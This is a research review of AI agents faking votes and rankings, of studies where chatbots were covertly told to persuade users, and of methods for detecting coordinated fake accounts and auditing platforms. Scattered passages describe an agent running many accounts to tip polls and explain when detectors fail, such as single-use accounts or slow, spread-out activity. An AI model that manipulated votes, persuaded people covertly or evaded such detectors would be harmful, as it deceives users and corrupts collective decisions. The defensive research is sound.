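Agents sometimes reveal their owners by accident. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 370,737 Moltbook posts from the site's first 12 days, and a pattern search flagged 26.8% of them as containing private information, such as login details, a location or the owner's identity. Pattern searches make mistakes. The owners were also mostly not trying to hide, and more careful owners would leave fewer clues.

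The researchers could also learn more from groups of agents than from single posts. They ranked agents by outside signs of credibility, including a verified email address and a proven link to an owner, and found that the top and bottom groups behaved differently. They then trained a model to predict which posts would receive upvotes. When agents from the bottom group supplied half the training data, the model's accuracy fell from 0.640 to 0.586, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A ranking system that learns from agents' votes could get worse even if no one has proved that any particular vote was false.

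An operator can repair a poll without knowing whether the agent or its owner decided to manipulate the votes. It only needs to identify and remove votes from ineligible accounts or from accounts under common control. Knowing who decided matters more for choosing whom to punish and how to prevent a repeat. If the owner gave the order, a penalty may deter others, but if the agent chose the method itself, its developer may need to change the model. The owner's instructions would help establish which happened, so a regulator that can demand them could learn far more than an outside researcher.

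### Reasons to expect smaller effects

AI persuasion has proved much weaker in everyday use than in short experiments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told some of the chatbots to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

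Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In the secret campaign, the AI rarely had an opportunity to argue. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage economic discussions, 40% of people in that group never encountered the subject.

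People also noticed the attempt to some extent. At the end, those with the persuasive chatbot gave it slightly higher ratings for "trying to persuade" them and for "feeling biased", by 0.13 and 0.12 points on five-point scales. These are averages, so they don't show how many people noticed. A rise of 0.13 could mean that one person in 15 raised the rating by two points and nobody else changed theirs. The survey also prompted participants to think about persuasion and bias, and they knew they might encounter persuasive material in the study. In ordinary use, without these cues, fewer people would probably notice.

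Velez and colleagues argue that a company's chatbot would have to raise politics more often or argue harder to have a larger effect, and that either would be easier to detect. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot could secretly change millions of minds. The argument applies less to false votes, because an agent that adds 30 votes to a tied poll doesn't have to persuade anyone. The herding that follows false votes also happens outside the laboratory, since Muchnik and colleagues and the Reddit researchers measured it on live sites.

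Past influence campaigns have achieved less than their size suggested. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that human labour made the operation expensive and slow to adapt, and that AI would remove those limits. That is plausible, but lower costs alone would not make people interested in the content.

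An AI does not automatically sway a small group either. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), 24 groups in South Korea, each with three senior members and one junior, made decisions about a company. In some groups an AI posted arguments against the emerging majority view, and in others it passed on the junior member's opinion. The final decision matched the seniors' preference in 80% of cases across all conditions, including groups with no AI. Senior members discounted messages they thought an AI had written. A covert agent would try to avoid this by passing as a person, so the result is more reassuring about AI that people can recognise.

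Capability also does not reduce the number of votes an agent needs. To overturn a lead of 1% by adding votes, it must add just over ten in a poll of 1,000 and just over 100,000 in a poll of ten million. Each vote needs an account that the operator accepts. An agent can run the accounts more cheaply than people could, but identity checks, fees and limits of one vote per registered member restrict it as much as anyone else. Rankings are more exposed than large polls because a few early votes can decide which posts people see.

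Defenders have AI too, and operators can train it on private records that attackers cannot see. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that benevolent swarms could counter malicious ones by arguing back, partly because honest defenders cannot use deception or impersonate people. That objection does not apply to software that looks for false accounts, which does not need to persuade or deceive anyone. Schroeder and colleagues describe detection as an arms race that aims to make manipulation more expensive and more likely to be discovered.

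AI that corrects false claims faces practical obstacles. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes a program she built to propose Community Notes about election rumours. Many government websites block automated visitors, so the program often has to wait for a journalist to report what an official has already announced. Raters may also fail to agree on a note. When influential accounts claimed that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, people and AI programs both proposed corrections, but none received enough support across political lines to appear. Requiring such support can block accurate AI notes as well as one-sided ones.

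### What experiments have and have not measured

No published experiment appears to have let a current AI agent alter a vote count or ranking while measuring who noticed. Predictions about such an agent therefore combine results from separate studies.

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People often mistake AI writing for human writing | Measured in several experiments |
| A few false votes can change how later people vote | Measured on live sites, using simple programs |
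| AI can supply most of the notes that a crowd approves | Measured on X |
| AI summaries can under-represent minority views | Measured, but without asking whether the group noticed |
| A language model can direct likes and comments | Documented by a company in a real operation |
| Thousands of agents can sustain separate, convincing identities while pursuing one goal | Simulated and projected |
| People would notice a capable agent's changes to a total less often than a simple program's | Extrapolated |

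Capable agents can avoid the clues that exposed earlier programs, but it is uncertain whether this makes readers less likely to notice altered votes. Readers who see only a total already had almost no way to recognise a simple program's votes, so a more capable agent cannot lower their detection rate much. Capability is likely to matter more to moderators and operators, who can examine account histories and timing.

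The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to testing both an AI's effect on a collective result and people's awareness of it. Each group had 24 members, and the researchers varied how many were AI agents. Members' descriptions were more similar when 12.5% of the group were agents than when none were. Agreement fell at 33% and 50%, then recovered at 75%. At 75%, the agents' ideas had entirely displaced the people's, although a measure of agreement alone would have been much the same as at 12.5%.

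People seem to have partly recognised this. As the share of agents rose, people agreed less with the final description and were somewhat more likely to say that AI had led the group to it, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. Their reluctance to copy partners they took for AI disappeared in the 75% group, so people in that group were the most willing to adopt the agents' wording, even though they agreed least with the final description.

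In the game's group with 33% agents, the researchers replaced the model with a smaller one from the same family. The new agents were less consistent from round to round, so they influenced the group's ideas less, and the people agreed with one another more. Agents told to stick to their own wording influenced the group's ideas more but reduced overall agreement by 9.6%, a change that an observer with a comparison group could detect.

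These results need to be replicated. The published test statistics imply that there was only one group at each main proportion, and the 75% group contained just six people. The agents also had no hidden goal, and the task involved describing shapes rather than voting. Both models came from an older generation than those now in use, so the proportions at which agents took over may not apply to current models.

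A direct test would randomly assign similar polls to no interference, a simple voting program or a capable agent, with both programs adding the same number of votes. Researchers would record unprompted complaints before asking anyone about manipulation. The untouched polls would provide a false alarm rate, and separate results for voters, moderators and the operator would show which groups detect the capable agent less often than the simple program. The researchers would have to either warn people that some polls might be manipulated, which would put them on guard, or deceive them, as the Zurich team did. A site built for the study, with members who agree beforehand to unspecified experiments, would reduce the ethical problem but would be less like an ordinary platform.

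## Detecting false votes from the platform's own records

Readers of a poll see the total, but its operator also has a record of every vote. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) lists the main things Facebook logs about an action: the account, time, type of action, target, and IP address. An operator can use these records to find accounts that keep voting for the same things, or totals that differ from the usual results of similar polls.

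Some operators also hold business records that help explain a surge. A product on Amazon may collect reviews quickly because its seller bought advertising, which Amazon can check. An outside critic who sees only the surge may wrongly call the reviews fake.

The poll of 1,000 votes, to which an agent added 30, shows how much these records are worth. An outsider could survey the public independently to test whether it really leans 51.5% to one side. The survey's power is its chance of finding a shift that exists. For 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the number of people needed is:

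*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

Here *p* is one half, *δ* is the shift, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard errors for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The agent moved the share by 1.46 points, so the survey needs about 9,200 people, nine times as many as voted. Even then, it would show only that the public is evenly divided, and the poll's 1,000 honest voters might still have leaned one way by chance.

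The operator can check the votes directly. If its staff could tell for certain whether an account belonged to an eligible person, a random check of 100 of the 1,030 votes would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false vote. Most operators can't, so they look for patterns in single accounts, in groups of accounts that act alike, and in the vote total.

### Features of single accounts

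A detector can learn from labelled examples which features distinguish bots from people. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) tested this on 2,432 old Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One detector used 24 features of an account's history and profile, such as its age, its ratio of followers to accounts followed, and the digits in its name. Another used 12 features of the account's text, such as the number of links and exclamation marks.

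Katyal measured performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen human, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ROC-AUC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold.

The history detector scored 0.977, the text detector 0.830, and a combination of the two 0.981. When Katyal edited the bots' posts to have as many links and hashtags as human ones, the text detector's score fell from 0.842 to 0.785 on the accounts set aside for this test, while the history detector's was essentially unchanged. An attacker can use a language model to rewrite a bot's posts but not to change the date the account opened, although they can buy old accounts.

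The detector would probably score below 0.977 on an ordinary platform. People labeled the accounts by looking at their profiles, so they may have relied on some of the features the detector later used. Nearly half of the human accounts also had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. A real person who reads and votes but rarely posts would be much harder to tell from a bot.

An account that only votes still leaves a pattern of choices that the site can check. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a test for sites that rank AI models by users' votes. The operator uses past votes to estimate how likely honest users are to make each choice, then calculates how likely they would be to produce an account's whole sequence. If honest users make a certain choice 10% of the time, the chance that one makes it five times out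 of five is one in 100,000, so among a million honest users who each faced the choice five times, about ten would do so by chance. An honest user with unusual tastes would be even more likely to fail the test.

The same problem affects any detector that searches for something rare. Suppose a site has a million accounts, of which 1% are automated, and its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of real users:

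| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Real | 990,000 | 19,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 29,300 |

Only about a third of the flags are correct. If the operator deleted every flagged account's votes, it would delete the votes of about two real people for each bot. To make nine in ten flags correct while still catching 95% of the bots, it would have to cut its false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

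Katyal's history detector had a precision of 93% on a set of accounts of which 43% were bots. Its published results imply a false alarm rate of about 5%. With the same error rates, its precision on the site above would be about 15%.

### Accounts that act alike

A group of accounts may keep voting for the same things at the same time, even if each account looks normal on its own. *CopyCatch* (2013) describes a Facebook system that searched for such groups using only records of who liked which page and when.

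Cao and colleagues extended the idea to other actions with a system called SynchroTrap. It treats two accounts' actions as a match if they share a target or an internet address and fall within a set time of each other, such as an hour. For each pair of accounts, it calculates the Jaccard similarity, the number of matches divided by the total number of actions the two accounts took, counting each matched pair once. If each account liked ten pages and eight of the likes match, the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap links similar accounts into clusters and flags the large ones.

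Cao and colleagues think attackers synchronise their accounts partly to save money. They have a limited number of machines, often for a limited time, and their customers want a certain number of likes by a deadline. The researchers' detection system, SynchroTrap, found more than two million malicious accounts on Facebook and Instagram in one month. Security specialists checked a random sample and judged over 99% of the flags correct, but they could not tell from this how many malicious accounts the system had missed.

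Outsiders can look for false votes in a platform's records if the platform publishes who did what and when. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched for groups of at least 50 accounts and ten projects in which each project had received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. They tested this rule and their check for barely used accounts on a known malware campaign, and together the two detected 81% of its projects and 76% of its accounts.

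Hao He and colleagues still consider their evidence too weak to justify punishing anyone, since that would usually require private data such as internet addresses. They identified 18,617 projects with suspected campaigns, so even with 99% precision, about 180 projects would be wrongly accused. Fake accounts also star popular projects that never paid for stars, apparently to look like normal users. The researchers therefore counted a project only if suspected fakes supplied more than half of its stars in at least one month and more than a tenth overall.

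### How much similarity to expect by chance

Two very active accounts will share many of the same popular posts even if their owners have never heard of each other. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, allow for this by shuffling the records of who shared what while keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity roughly the same. The p-value for a pair of accounts is the proportion of shuffled pairs that are at least as similar as the real pair.

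In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. For the less active pair, fewer than 1% of shuffled pairs were that similar, which is suspicious, but for the more active pair, over 90% were. A detector with a fixed similarity threshold would have treated both pairs the same way.

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine known operations. The best version averaged a ROC-AUC of about 0.75, but results ranged from almost 1 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where it tended to rank the comparison accounts as more suspicious than the operation's own accounts.

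The results also depend on which coincidences the researchers attribute to chance. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) studied seven types of action in 26 known operations. They classed 84% of the cases as easy to detect when they treated almost any pattern in timing as a sign of coordination, but only 36% when they allowed for the wave of attention that each post or link attracts.

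They also calculated when detection should be impossible. They define the signal as the average of −ln(*p*) over pairs of coordinated accounts, minus one. It is zero for accounts that act independently, and a signal of one means that the typical p-value has fallen from about 0.37 to 0.14. If a small group of *k* accounts hides among *n*, no test is reliable when the signal is below roughly:

√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1))

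For 30 false accounts among 1,030 voters, the limit is about 0.5, and the fast methods that the paper analyses need a signal of about 1.1. If the same 30 accounts are among 100,000 voters, the limit rises to about 0.75 and the fast methods need nearly 11. A small group is therefore much harder to find on a large site. Combining several types of action should help in theory, but every operation that was easy to detect this way was already easy to detect from a single type.

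Iannucci and colleagues found that their search programs almost always returned a cluster that looked too tightly connected to have arisen by chance. Under one definition of chance, they classed 51 cases as impossible to detect. One program still found a statistically significant cluster in 47 of them, but that cluster typically contained few or none of the operation's accounts. A tight cluster on a network diagram is therefore poor evidence that someone is directing the accounts.

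### Distortion of the total itself

Guo and colleagues begin with the total and look at accounts only afterwards. For each batch of ratings, their method sees a histogram (the share of ratings at each level), the number of ratings and a reference distribution, which describes what honest ratings should look like. It then calculates:

*d* = *W*(*H*, *R*) − *b*

*W* is the Wasserstein distance between the histogram *H* and the reference *R*, which is the smallest average distance that ratings would have to move to turn one into the other. If a tenth of the ratings would have to move by one star, the distance is 0.1. *b* is the average distance that the same number of honest ratings would produce by chance. If *b* were not subtracted, evidence would accumulate even against products with honest ratings.

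In a poll with two options, *W* is the difference in share. The agent's 30 votes moved the share 1.46 points from an even split, but 1,030 honest votes would differ from an even split by 1.24 points on average by chance. That leaves *d* at about 0.2 points, which is very weak evidence of false votes.

The evidence can accumulate if the same accounts interfere repeatedly. Once the method has fixed *d* for every batch, it calculates a score for each account:

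*S* = sum of (*a* × *d*) over all batches

Here *a* is the number of votes or ratings the account contributed to the batch. In honest batches, positive and negative values of *d* tend to cancel. If an agent added 30 votes to each of many evenly divided polls, *d* would average about 0.5 points, with chance variation among the honest votes included. After 15 such polls, the agent's accounts would typically score about two standard errors above accounts that had voted in 15 honest polls.

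A real person who voted in the same 15 manipulated polls would get the same score as the agent's accounts. The score measures how often an account appears in distorted totals, not whether the account distorted them, so Guo and colleagues recommend using it to choose which accounts to investigate, not to punish accounts automatically.

### The tests on Amazon reviews

Guo and colleagues put false ratings in copies of old Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They used a product's first 120 reviews as its reference, then changed six ratings in a later block of 30 to five stars. They assigned the false ratings to invented accounts that each reviewed eight products. Every account had a twin with the same products and review times, but the twin's blocks kept their original ratings.

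Counting reviews could not distinguish the altered version of each block from the original, so its ROC-AUC was exactly 0.5. The researchers' method scored 0.744 when they compared the two versions directly. An operator never has the original, but the score it could calculate from a single version did about as well (0.755). In another test, the researchers moved ratings towards the extremes without changing the average. Monitoring only the average could not detect this change, while the method scored 0.909.

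They then combined their score with co-activity, which measures how often an account reviews products that the same other accounts also review. They created one group of accounts that distorted ratings without working in fixed teams, and another that worked in fixed teams without distorting ratings.

| Accounts to find | Distortion score | Co-activity score | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted ratings, no fixed teams | 0.748 | 0.500 | Not given |
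| Fixed teams, undistorted ratings | 0.500 | 1.000 | Not given |
| A mixture of the two | 0.624 | 0.750 | 0.874 |

Adding the two scores together raised the ROC-AUC to 0.874, from 0.750 for the better single score. The gain is a good reason to use both, but its size depends on the artificial design, in which each score was useless against one of the groups. Real campaigns may leave both kinds of evidence or neither.

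A harder test mixed the invented accounts with about 1.68 million historical ones. To find half of the invented accounts, an investigator would have had to check 5,144 accounts ranked by distortion score, but only 907 ranked by number of reviews. Counting reviews worked better because few of the historical accounts had written as many as eight in this data. Among accounts with exactly eight reviews, the typical invented account had a higher distortion score than about 93% of the historical ones.

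The method can also give false accounts a lower score than honest ones. In a test limited to blocks with at least nine ratings below five stars, the researchers changed only three ratings to five stars, and the ROC-AUC fell to 0.182. These blocks already had unusually many poor ratings, so a few false five-star ratings made them look more like the reference. With nine false ratings, the blocks moved past the reference and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.838.

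### A reference made from polluted data

The method compares new ratings with old ones and assumes that the old ones are sound. Suppose an agent has interfered with every past poll on a site, so the historical average is 51.5% for one side when honest votes would split evenly. A new poll with the same interference will match that average. An honest poll that splits evenly will appear distorted by 1.5 points, and the method will add to the scores of the real people who voted in it.

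*Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection* (2018) describes earlier detectors that compare a product's recent ratings with all the ratings it has received. False ratings that such a detector misses become part of that comparison, so a slow campaign could make its own later ratings look normal.

An operator could discard suspicious history, but a shorter reference makes detection less accurate. When Guo and colleagues cut the reference from 120 reviews to 60, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.744 to 0.618. The operator could also borrow data from similar products, as Guo and colleagues did to a small extent, but this doesn't help if someone has manipulated the whole category.

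Opinions also change without manipulation. In later Amazon reviews that the researchers had not altered, *d* averaged 0.104 stars even after they allowed for chance and for the limited size of the reference. Their six false five-star ratings changed the distance by only 0.076 stars on average. Ordinary change over time could therefore hide the manipulation or be mistaken for it. The researchers recommend making no judgement where the reference is poor.

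### Real crowds that look coordinated

Players on Steam, a shop for computer games, sometimes post many negative reviews at once because they are angry about a company's decision. This is called a review bomb, which Steamworks' *User Reviews*, the shop's guidance for developers, defines as "an anomalous change in volume and sentiment". The accounts belong to real players, so a check for bots would find nothing wrong.

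Valve, which runs Steam, uses an automated tool to alert staff to unusual review activity, and they then look for the cause, according to PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs*. If players are complaining about a broken feature, their reviews count. If the complaint has nothing to do with the game, Valve leaves every review from that period out of the score, including ordinary ones. The records can show that something unusual happened, but staff have to judge which complaints are relevant.

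The film site IMDb faced a similar problem in 2023 with Disney's remake of *The Little Mermaid*. TheWrap's *‘The Little Mermaid’ Review-Bombing Prompts IMDb to Tweak Rating System* reports that more than 17,000 of about 43,000 ratings were one star out of ten. IMDb displayed a notice about "unusual voting activity" and changed how it weighted the votes, which gave the film a score of seven. Readers could see from the notice that the score was not a simple average, but they could not tell whether the one-star votes came from bots, from people who had not seen the film or from disappointed viewers.

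### Too few known answers

Researchers can measure a detector's errors only if they know which accounts are false. For influence operations, they usually rely on lists of accounts that a platform has already caught. Iannucci and colleagues found that their method identified these accounts best when it used the simplest assumptions about timing, which suggests that the people running the accounts were not trying to imitate normal behaviour. Since careful operations are less likely to be on such lists, a detector could do well in tests and still miss them.

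The researchers in Riga bought false votes, which gave them examples they knew were false. Hao He and colleagues chose not to buy GitHub stars, because doing so would have funded the sellers and created spam. They relied instead on indirect evidence that the stars were fake. A high share of the projects suspected of having fake stars had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample.

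Bots are easy to distinguish from randomly chosen users, many of whom hardly post. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors on real people who post as often as bots do. It also warns that retraining a detector on its own past decisions can reinforce its mistakes and may lead it to suppress legitimate minority views. User reports provide labels that don't come from the detector, but they also contain errors.

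### Activity spread over time and accounts

A one-hour matching window would easily catch the Moltbook accounts, whose comments typically came seconds apart, but not accounts that act days apart. An operator can widen the window, but this also matches more real people by coincidence. Waiting has drawbacks for the attacker too, because the poll may close and late votes attract fewer followers than early ones.

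He and colleagues argue that sellers of fake stars can't avoid detection entirely, since they must either use new, disposable accounts or make the same accounts act together to meet delivery dates. This is a good argument about sellers, but it applies less to an agent that works for its owner, has no delivery date and can spend months giving each account a believable history.

The distortion score also fails when each account is used only once. When Guo and colleagues assigned every false rating to a different account, the score's ROC-AUC was 0.500, no better than chance, compared with 0.797 when each account submitted 16. New accounts may be expensive, and a platform's operator can limit the supply by making accounts harder to open.

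An agent that never stops is also hard to identify. In a simulation where false accounts were no more active than real ones, the distortion score separated the two perfectly when the campaign ran a fifth of the time. When the campaign ran constantly, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.507, close to chance, because every total was distorted and every participating account accumulated the same evidence against it. The totals still differed measurably from the reference, so an operator could know that its results were wrong without knowing which votes to remove.

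## Audits from outside the platform

An operator's records protect the public only if the operator checks them and reports what it finds. It may not do so if it changed the ranking itself or prefers not to know how many of its votes are false. Outsiders can still audit the platform by requesting many rankings under known conditions and comparing the results. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) quotes a definition of this kind of audit as "repeatedly and systematically querying an algorithm with inputs and observing the corresponding outputs". The idea comes from tests for hiring discrimination, in which researchers change one detail of a job application, such as the applicant's race, and see whether employers respond differently.

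### Test accounts, volunteers and repeated collection

A sock puppet is a test account that a researcher creates and a script operates. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used sock puppets because they imitate a user's experience while letting the researcher control what each account follows and does.

For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers created 25 accounts that posed as people aged 22 to 25 and assigned each a political leaning. They then collected about 60 recommended videos per account to check that TikTok had learned the leaning. TikTok plays videos automatically, and watching one can change what it recommends next, so the researchers had to collect the recommendations without appearing to watch them.

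Researchers can also create pairs of accounts that differ in only one respect. But even identical accounts may get different lists, because a new post arrives between two requests or the platform is testing a feature on one account. To measure this noise, researchers need identical pairs as well. Suppose identical accounts share eight of their top ten results on average, and accounts that differ only in gender share seven. Gender then explains a difference of about one result, since noise alone would account for the other two.

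Volunteers can supply more realistic data than test accounts by installing a browser extension that records what they see, a method called data donation. Their accounts have years of real activity and would be harder for an operator to single out. An operator that recognised a test account could show it an unaltered ranking, much as malicious voting software might behave correctly when it recognised an auditor. However, people who volunteer may not be typical users.

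Some rankings are the same for everyone, so researchers can study them without special accounts. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* collected Reddit's r/popular feed repeatedly for 11 months. Repeated collection can show when a ranking changed.

### Political searches on Google

Robertson and colleagues used paired comparisons with volunteers to measure how much Google personalised political search results. They recruited 187 people in the United States over about a month, starting on 19 January 2017, the day before Donald Trump's inauguration.

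Each participant installed a browser extension that ran the same searches at the same time in a standard window and an incognito window. Only the standard window sent Google the cookies that identified the participant. The extension searched for 21 terms, such as "Donald Trump", "republican" and "China", and for the four suggestions that Google offered for each. This produced 15,337 pairs of results pages.

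Searching in both windows at the same time reduced the chance that breaking news would change one list but not the other. Both windows also ran on the same computer, so they normally shared a location, and the difference between the lists does not capture personalisation by location.

To compare two lists, Robertson and colleagues used rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to differences near the top. At each depth *d*, let *A* be the share of the first *d* results that appear in both lists. Then:

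RBO = (1 − *p*) × sum of (*p*^(*d* − 1) × *A*) over all depths

The personalisation score is 1 − RBO (rank-biased overlap), so it is zero for identical lists and one for lists with nothing in common. The researchers set *p* at 0.938, which gives the first 13 results about 80% of the weight, roughly their share of clicks. With this setting, swapping the first two results gives a score of 0.062, while swapping the ninth and tenth gives about 0.004.

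Personalisation was fairly low overall. It was 19.3% higher for people logged in to a Google account than for those who were not, and did not differ significantly by political party. It peaked on 20 January, when it was 37.6% higher than on 17 February. The paper describes 20 January as the day after Trump's inauguration, but he was inaugurated that day.

The comparison between dates is weaker than the comparison between windows because the researchers recruited different people each week. They also treated pairs of pages as independent observations in their significance tests, although each person supplied many pairs, so the tests probably overstate how certain the differences between groups are.

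The study had no pairs of incognito windows to measure noise, so some of what it counts as personalisation may be random variation that would have appeared between any two windows. The higher scores for logged-in users are better evidence of personalisation, since random variation should affect logged-in and logged-out users about equally.

The method would also miss a covert change that affected everyone. If Google moved a page from third place to thirtieth for all users, both windows would show the altered order, and the personalisation score would not rise. Detecting that change would require earlier results for the same search, or some other evidence of where the page belonged.

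### Feeds on X and TikTok

*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) used two test accounts that differed only in name and gender. X's default feed, For You, mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts X selects from elsewhere. Only 20% of the posts in the test accounts' feeds came from accounts they followed.

The researchers collected posts by 436 German members of parliament and compared how often each party's members appeared in the feed with how often they posted. They suggest that the results may have differed between parties because members of the far-right AfD and the left-wing BSW attract more likes and reposts than those of the SPD, CDU and Greens.

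The feed could favour some parties without anyone at X intending it. Suppose a party writes 20% of politicians' posts but supplies 30% of those in the feed. Its posts may be more popular, someone may have bought likes for them, or X may have given the party an advantage, and the 30% alone would not show which. With only two accounts, the researchers also could not tell whether a difference between the feeds came from gender or from chance.

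*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger audit, with 323 experiments using test accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. The accounts first watched videos that favoured one party, and the researchers then recorded what TikTok recommended. The accounts viewed about 394,000 videos between April and November 2024.

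Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing side. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for public measures of engagement, such as likes, views and comments. Popularity is therefore a less likely explanation, but TikTok can use information that outsiders cannot see, such as how long people watch each video.

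Results for X, formerly Twitter, depend on the period and on what researchers measure. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Bandy and Diakopoulos found in 2021 that Twitter's algorithm increased test accounts' exposure to niche partisan accounts and reduced their exposure to sources popular with both sides. A more recent audit found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors. *Rabble-Rousers* says it only describes what users experienced, because it does not separate the algorithm's effect from users' preferences.

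### What an audit can and cannot establish

A well-designed audit can show that two kinds of account received different rankings, or that rankings changed on a certain date. The more data it collects, the smaller the differences it can detect. If an account receives 60 political videos and on average half favour each side, the standard error of one side's share is about 6.5 percentage points. A change that raised that share from 50% to 55% would be hard to distinguish from chance. Across 25 accounts, the standard error would fall to about 1.3 points if every video were independent, but the real figure would be higher because videos recommended to the same account are not independent.

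A sudden change in a feed does not prove tampering. If every test account began to see more posts from one party on the same day, the operator might have altered its algorithm, but a scandal or a campaign of false likes might also explain it. Researchers can narrow down the cause by checking feeds on other subjects or in other countries. If those changed too, a general update to the algorithm becomes more likely than a political scandal.

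None of this would show why the operator made a change or what order people would otherwise have seen. The researchers who studied Booking.com could compare its scores with the ratings guests had entered, but a feed has no publicly known correct order.

Researchers also have to record personalized rankings as they appear. A platform builds each feed from the posts available at that moment and the user's history. By the time people suspect the ranking has changed, the earlier posts may have gained thousands of likes or disappeared, and the account will have a longer history. Unless someone saved the earlier rankings, outsiders have nothing to compare with the new ones. Researchers therefore need to start collecting before they have a reason to be suspicious, which is expensive and often turns up nothing.

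### Published code and proofs that it ran

Operators sometimes publish their ranking code to show that it is fair. Twitter did so in 2023 but kept the model weights secret (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024, *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*). The weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to score each post. Without them, outsiders could study how the system worked but could not reproduce its rankings.

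Publishing the weights too would not prove that the live system used them. An operator could publish one program and run another, or run the published program and then remove certain posts from its results. To check, an outsider would have to give the published program the same information as the live system, including users' private histories, and compare the two rankings.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues propose a way to check a hidden model with cryptography. The operator first publishes a commitment to its data and weights, such as a hash, which is a short code calculated from them. The hash does not reveal the data or weights, but it would no longer match if the operator changed them. The operator also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm, without seeing the data or weights, that training on the committed data produced those weights.

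An outsider can then request a test, for example of whether the system is suppressing certain posts. The operator runs the test privately and publishes the result with a proof that it ran the test correctly on the committed data and weights.

Auditing a recommender system this way cost as little as $10, but that was for a small model trained on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of checking X. Anyone could verify a proof in about 10 milliseconds, but producing one for a single training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. If each feed needed a 47.5-second proof, a platform that built a billion feeds a day would need about 550,000 machines running constantly.

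Random checks would take much less work. The operator could commit to each feed as it built it, and outsiders could later ask it to prove a few chosen at random. As with Wallach's tests of voting devices, 500 checks would almost certainly catch an operator that had altered 1% of the feeds.

Users would still need a way to confirm that the feed they see is the one the operator committed to. A proof also covers only the calculation. If an agent added 30 votes to a poll of 1,000, the operator could still prove that it had counted 1,030 votes correctly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect against data manipulation. They also acknowledge that the method reveals the model's design, though not its weights.

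### Legal access in the European Union

Researchers could learn more if the law let them see an operator's records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers this access. According to Peers (2026, *Digital Services Act*), the European Commission, which enforces the Act against these companies, added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026.

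Article 40 of the Act provides two kinds of access:

| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
| In effect | Since 2023 | Since October 2025 |
| Who decides on applications | The platform | A national regulator, usually Ireland's |
| Must the researcher belong to a research organisation? | No | Yes |

Non-public data could address some of the main weaknesses of outside audits. Platforms constantly run A/B tests, randomly showing different versions of a feature to different users. Researchers have asked for data from these tests, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a conference talk. If a platform had tested a ranking change this way, its records would show what similar users saw without the change.

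No researcher seems to have obtained non-public data yet. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May. In September, Bruns wrote that they had approved none.

One rejected application shows how demanding the process is. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a request for TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026, finding that the team had failed to meet five of the seven conditions.

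Two of the three team members had taken part in a pilot of the process, and all three worked at Dutch universities. They still failed to prove they were eligible researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the regulator that made the decision. They also had not given enough detail about data security or why they needed so much data. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers from the start. They accept that strict safeguards are reasonable for such sensitive data, but a process that takes months is of little use to someone who suspects manipulation a week before an election.

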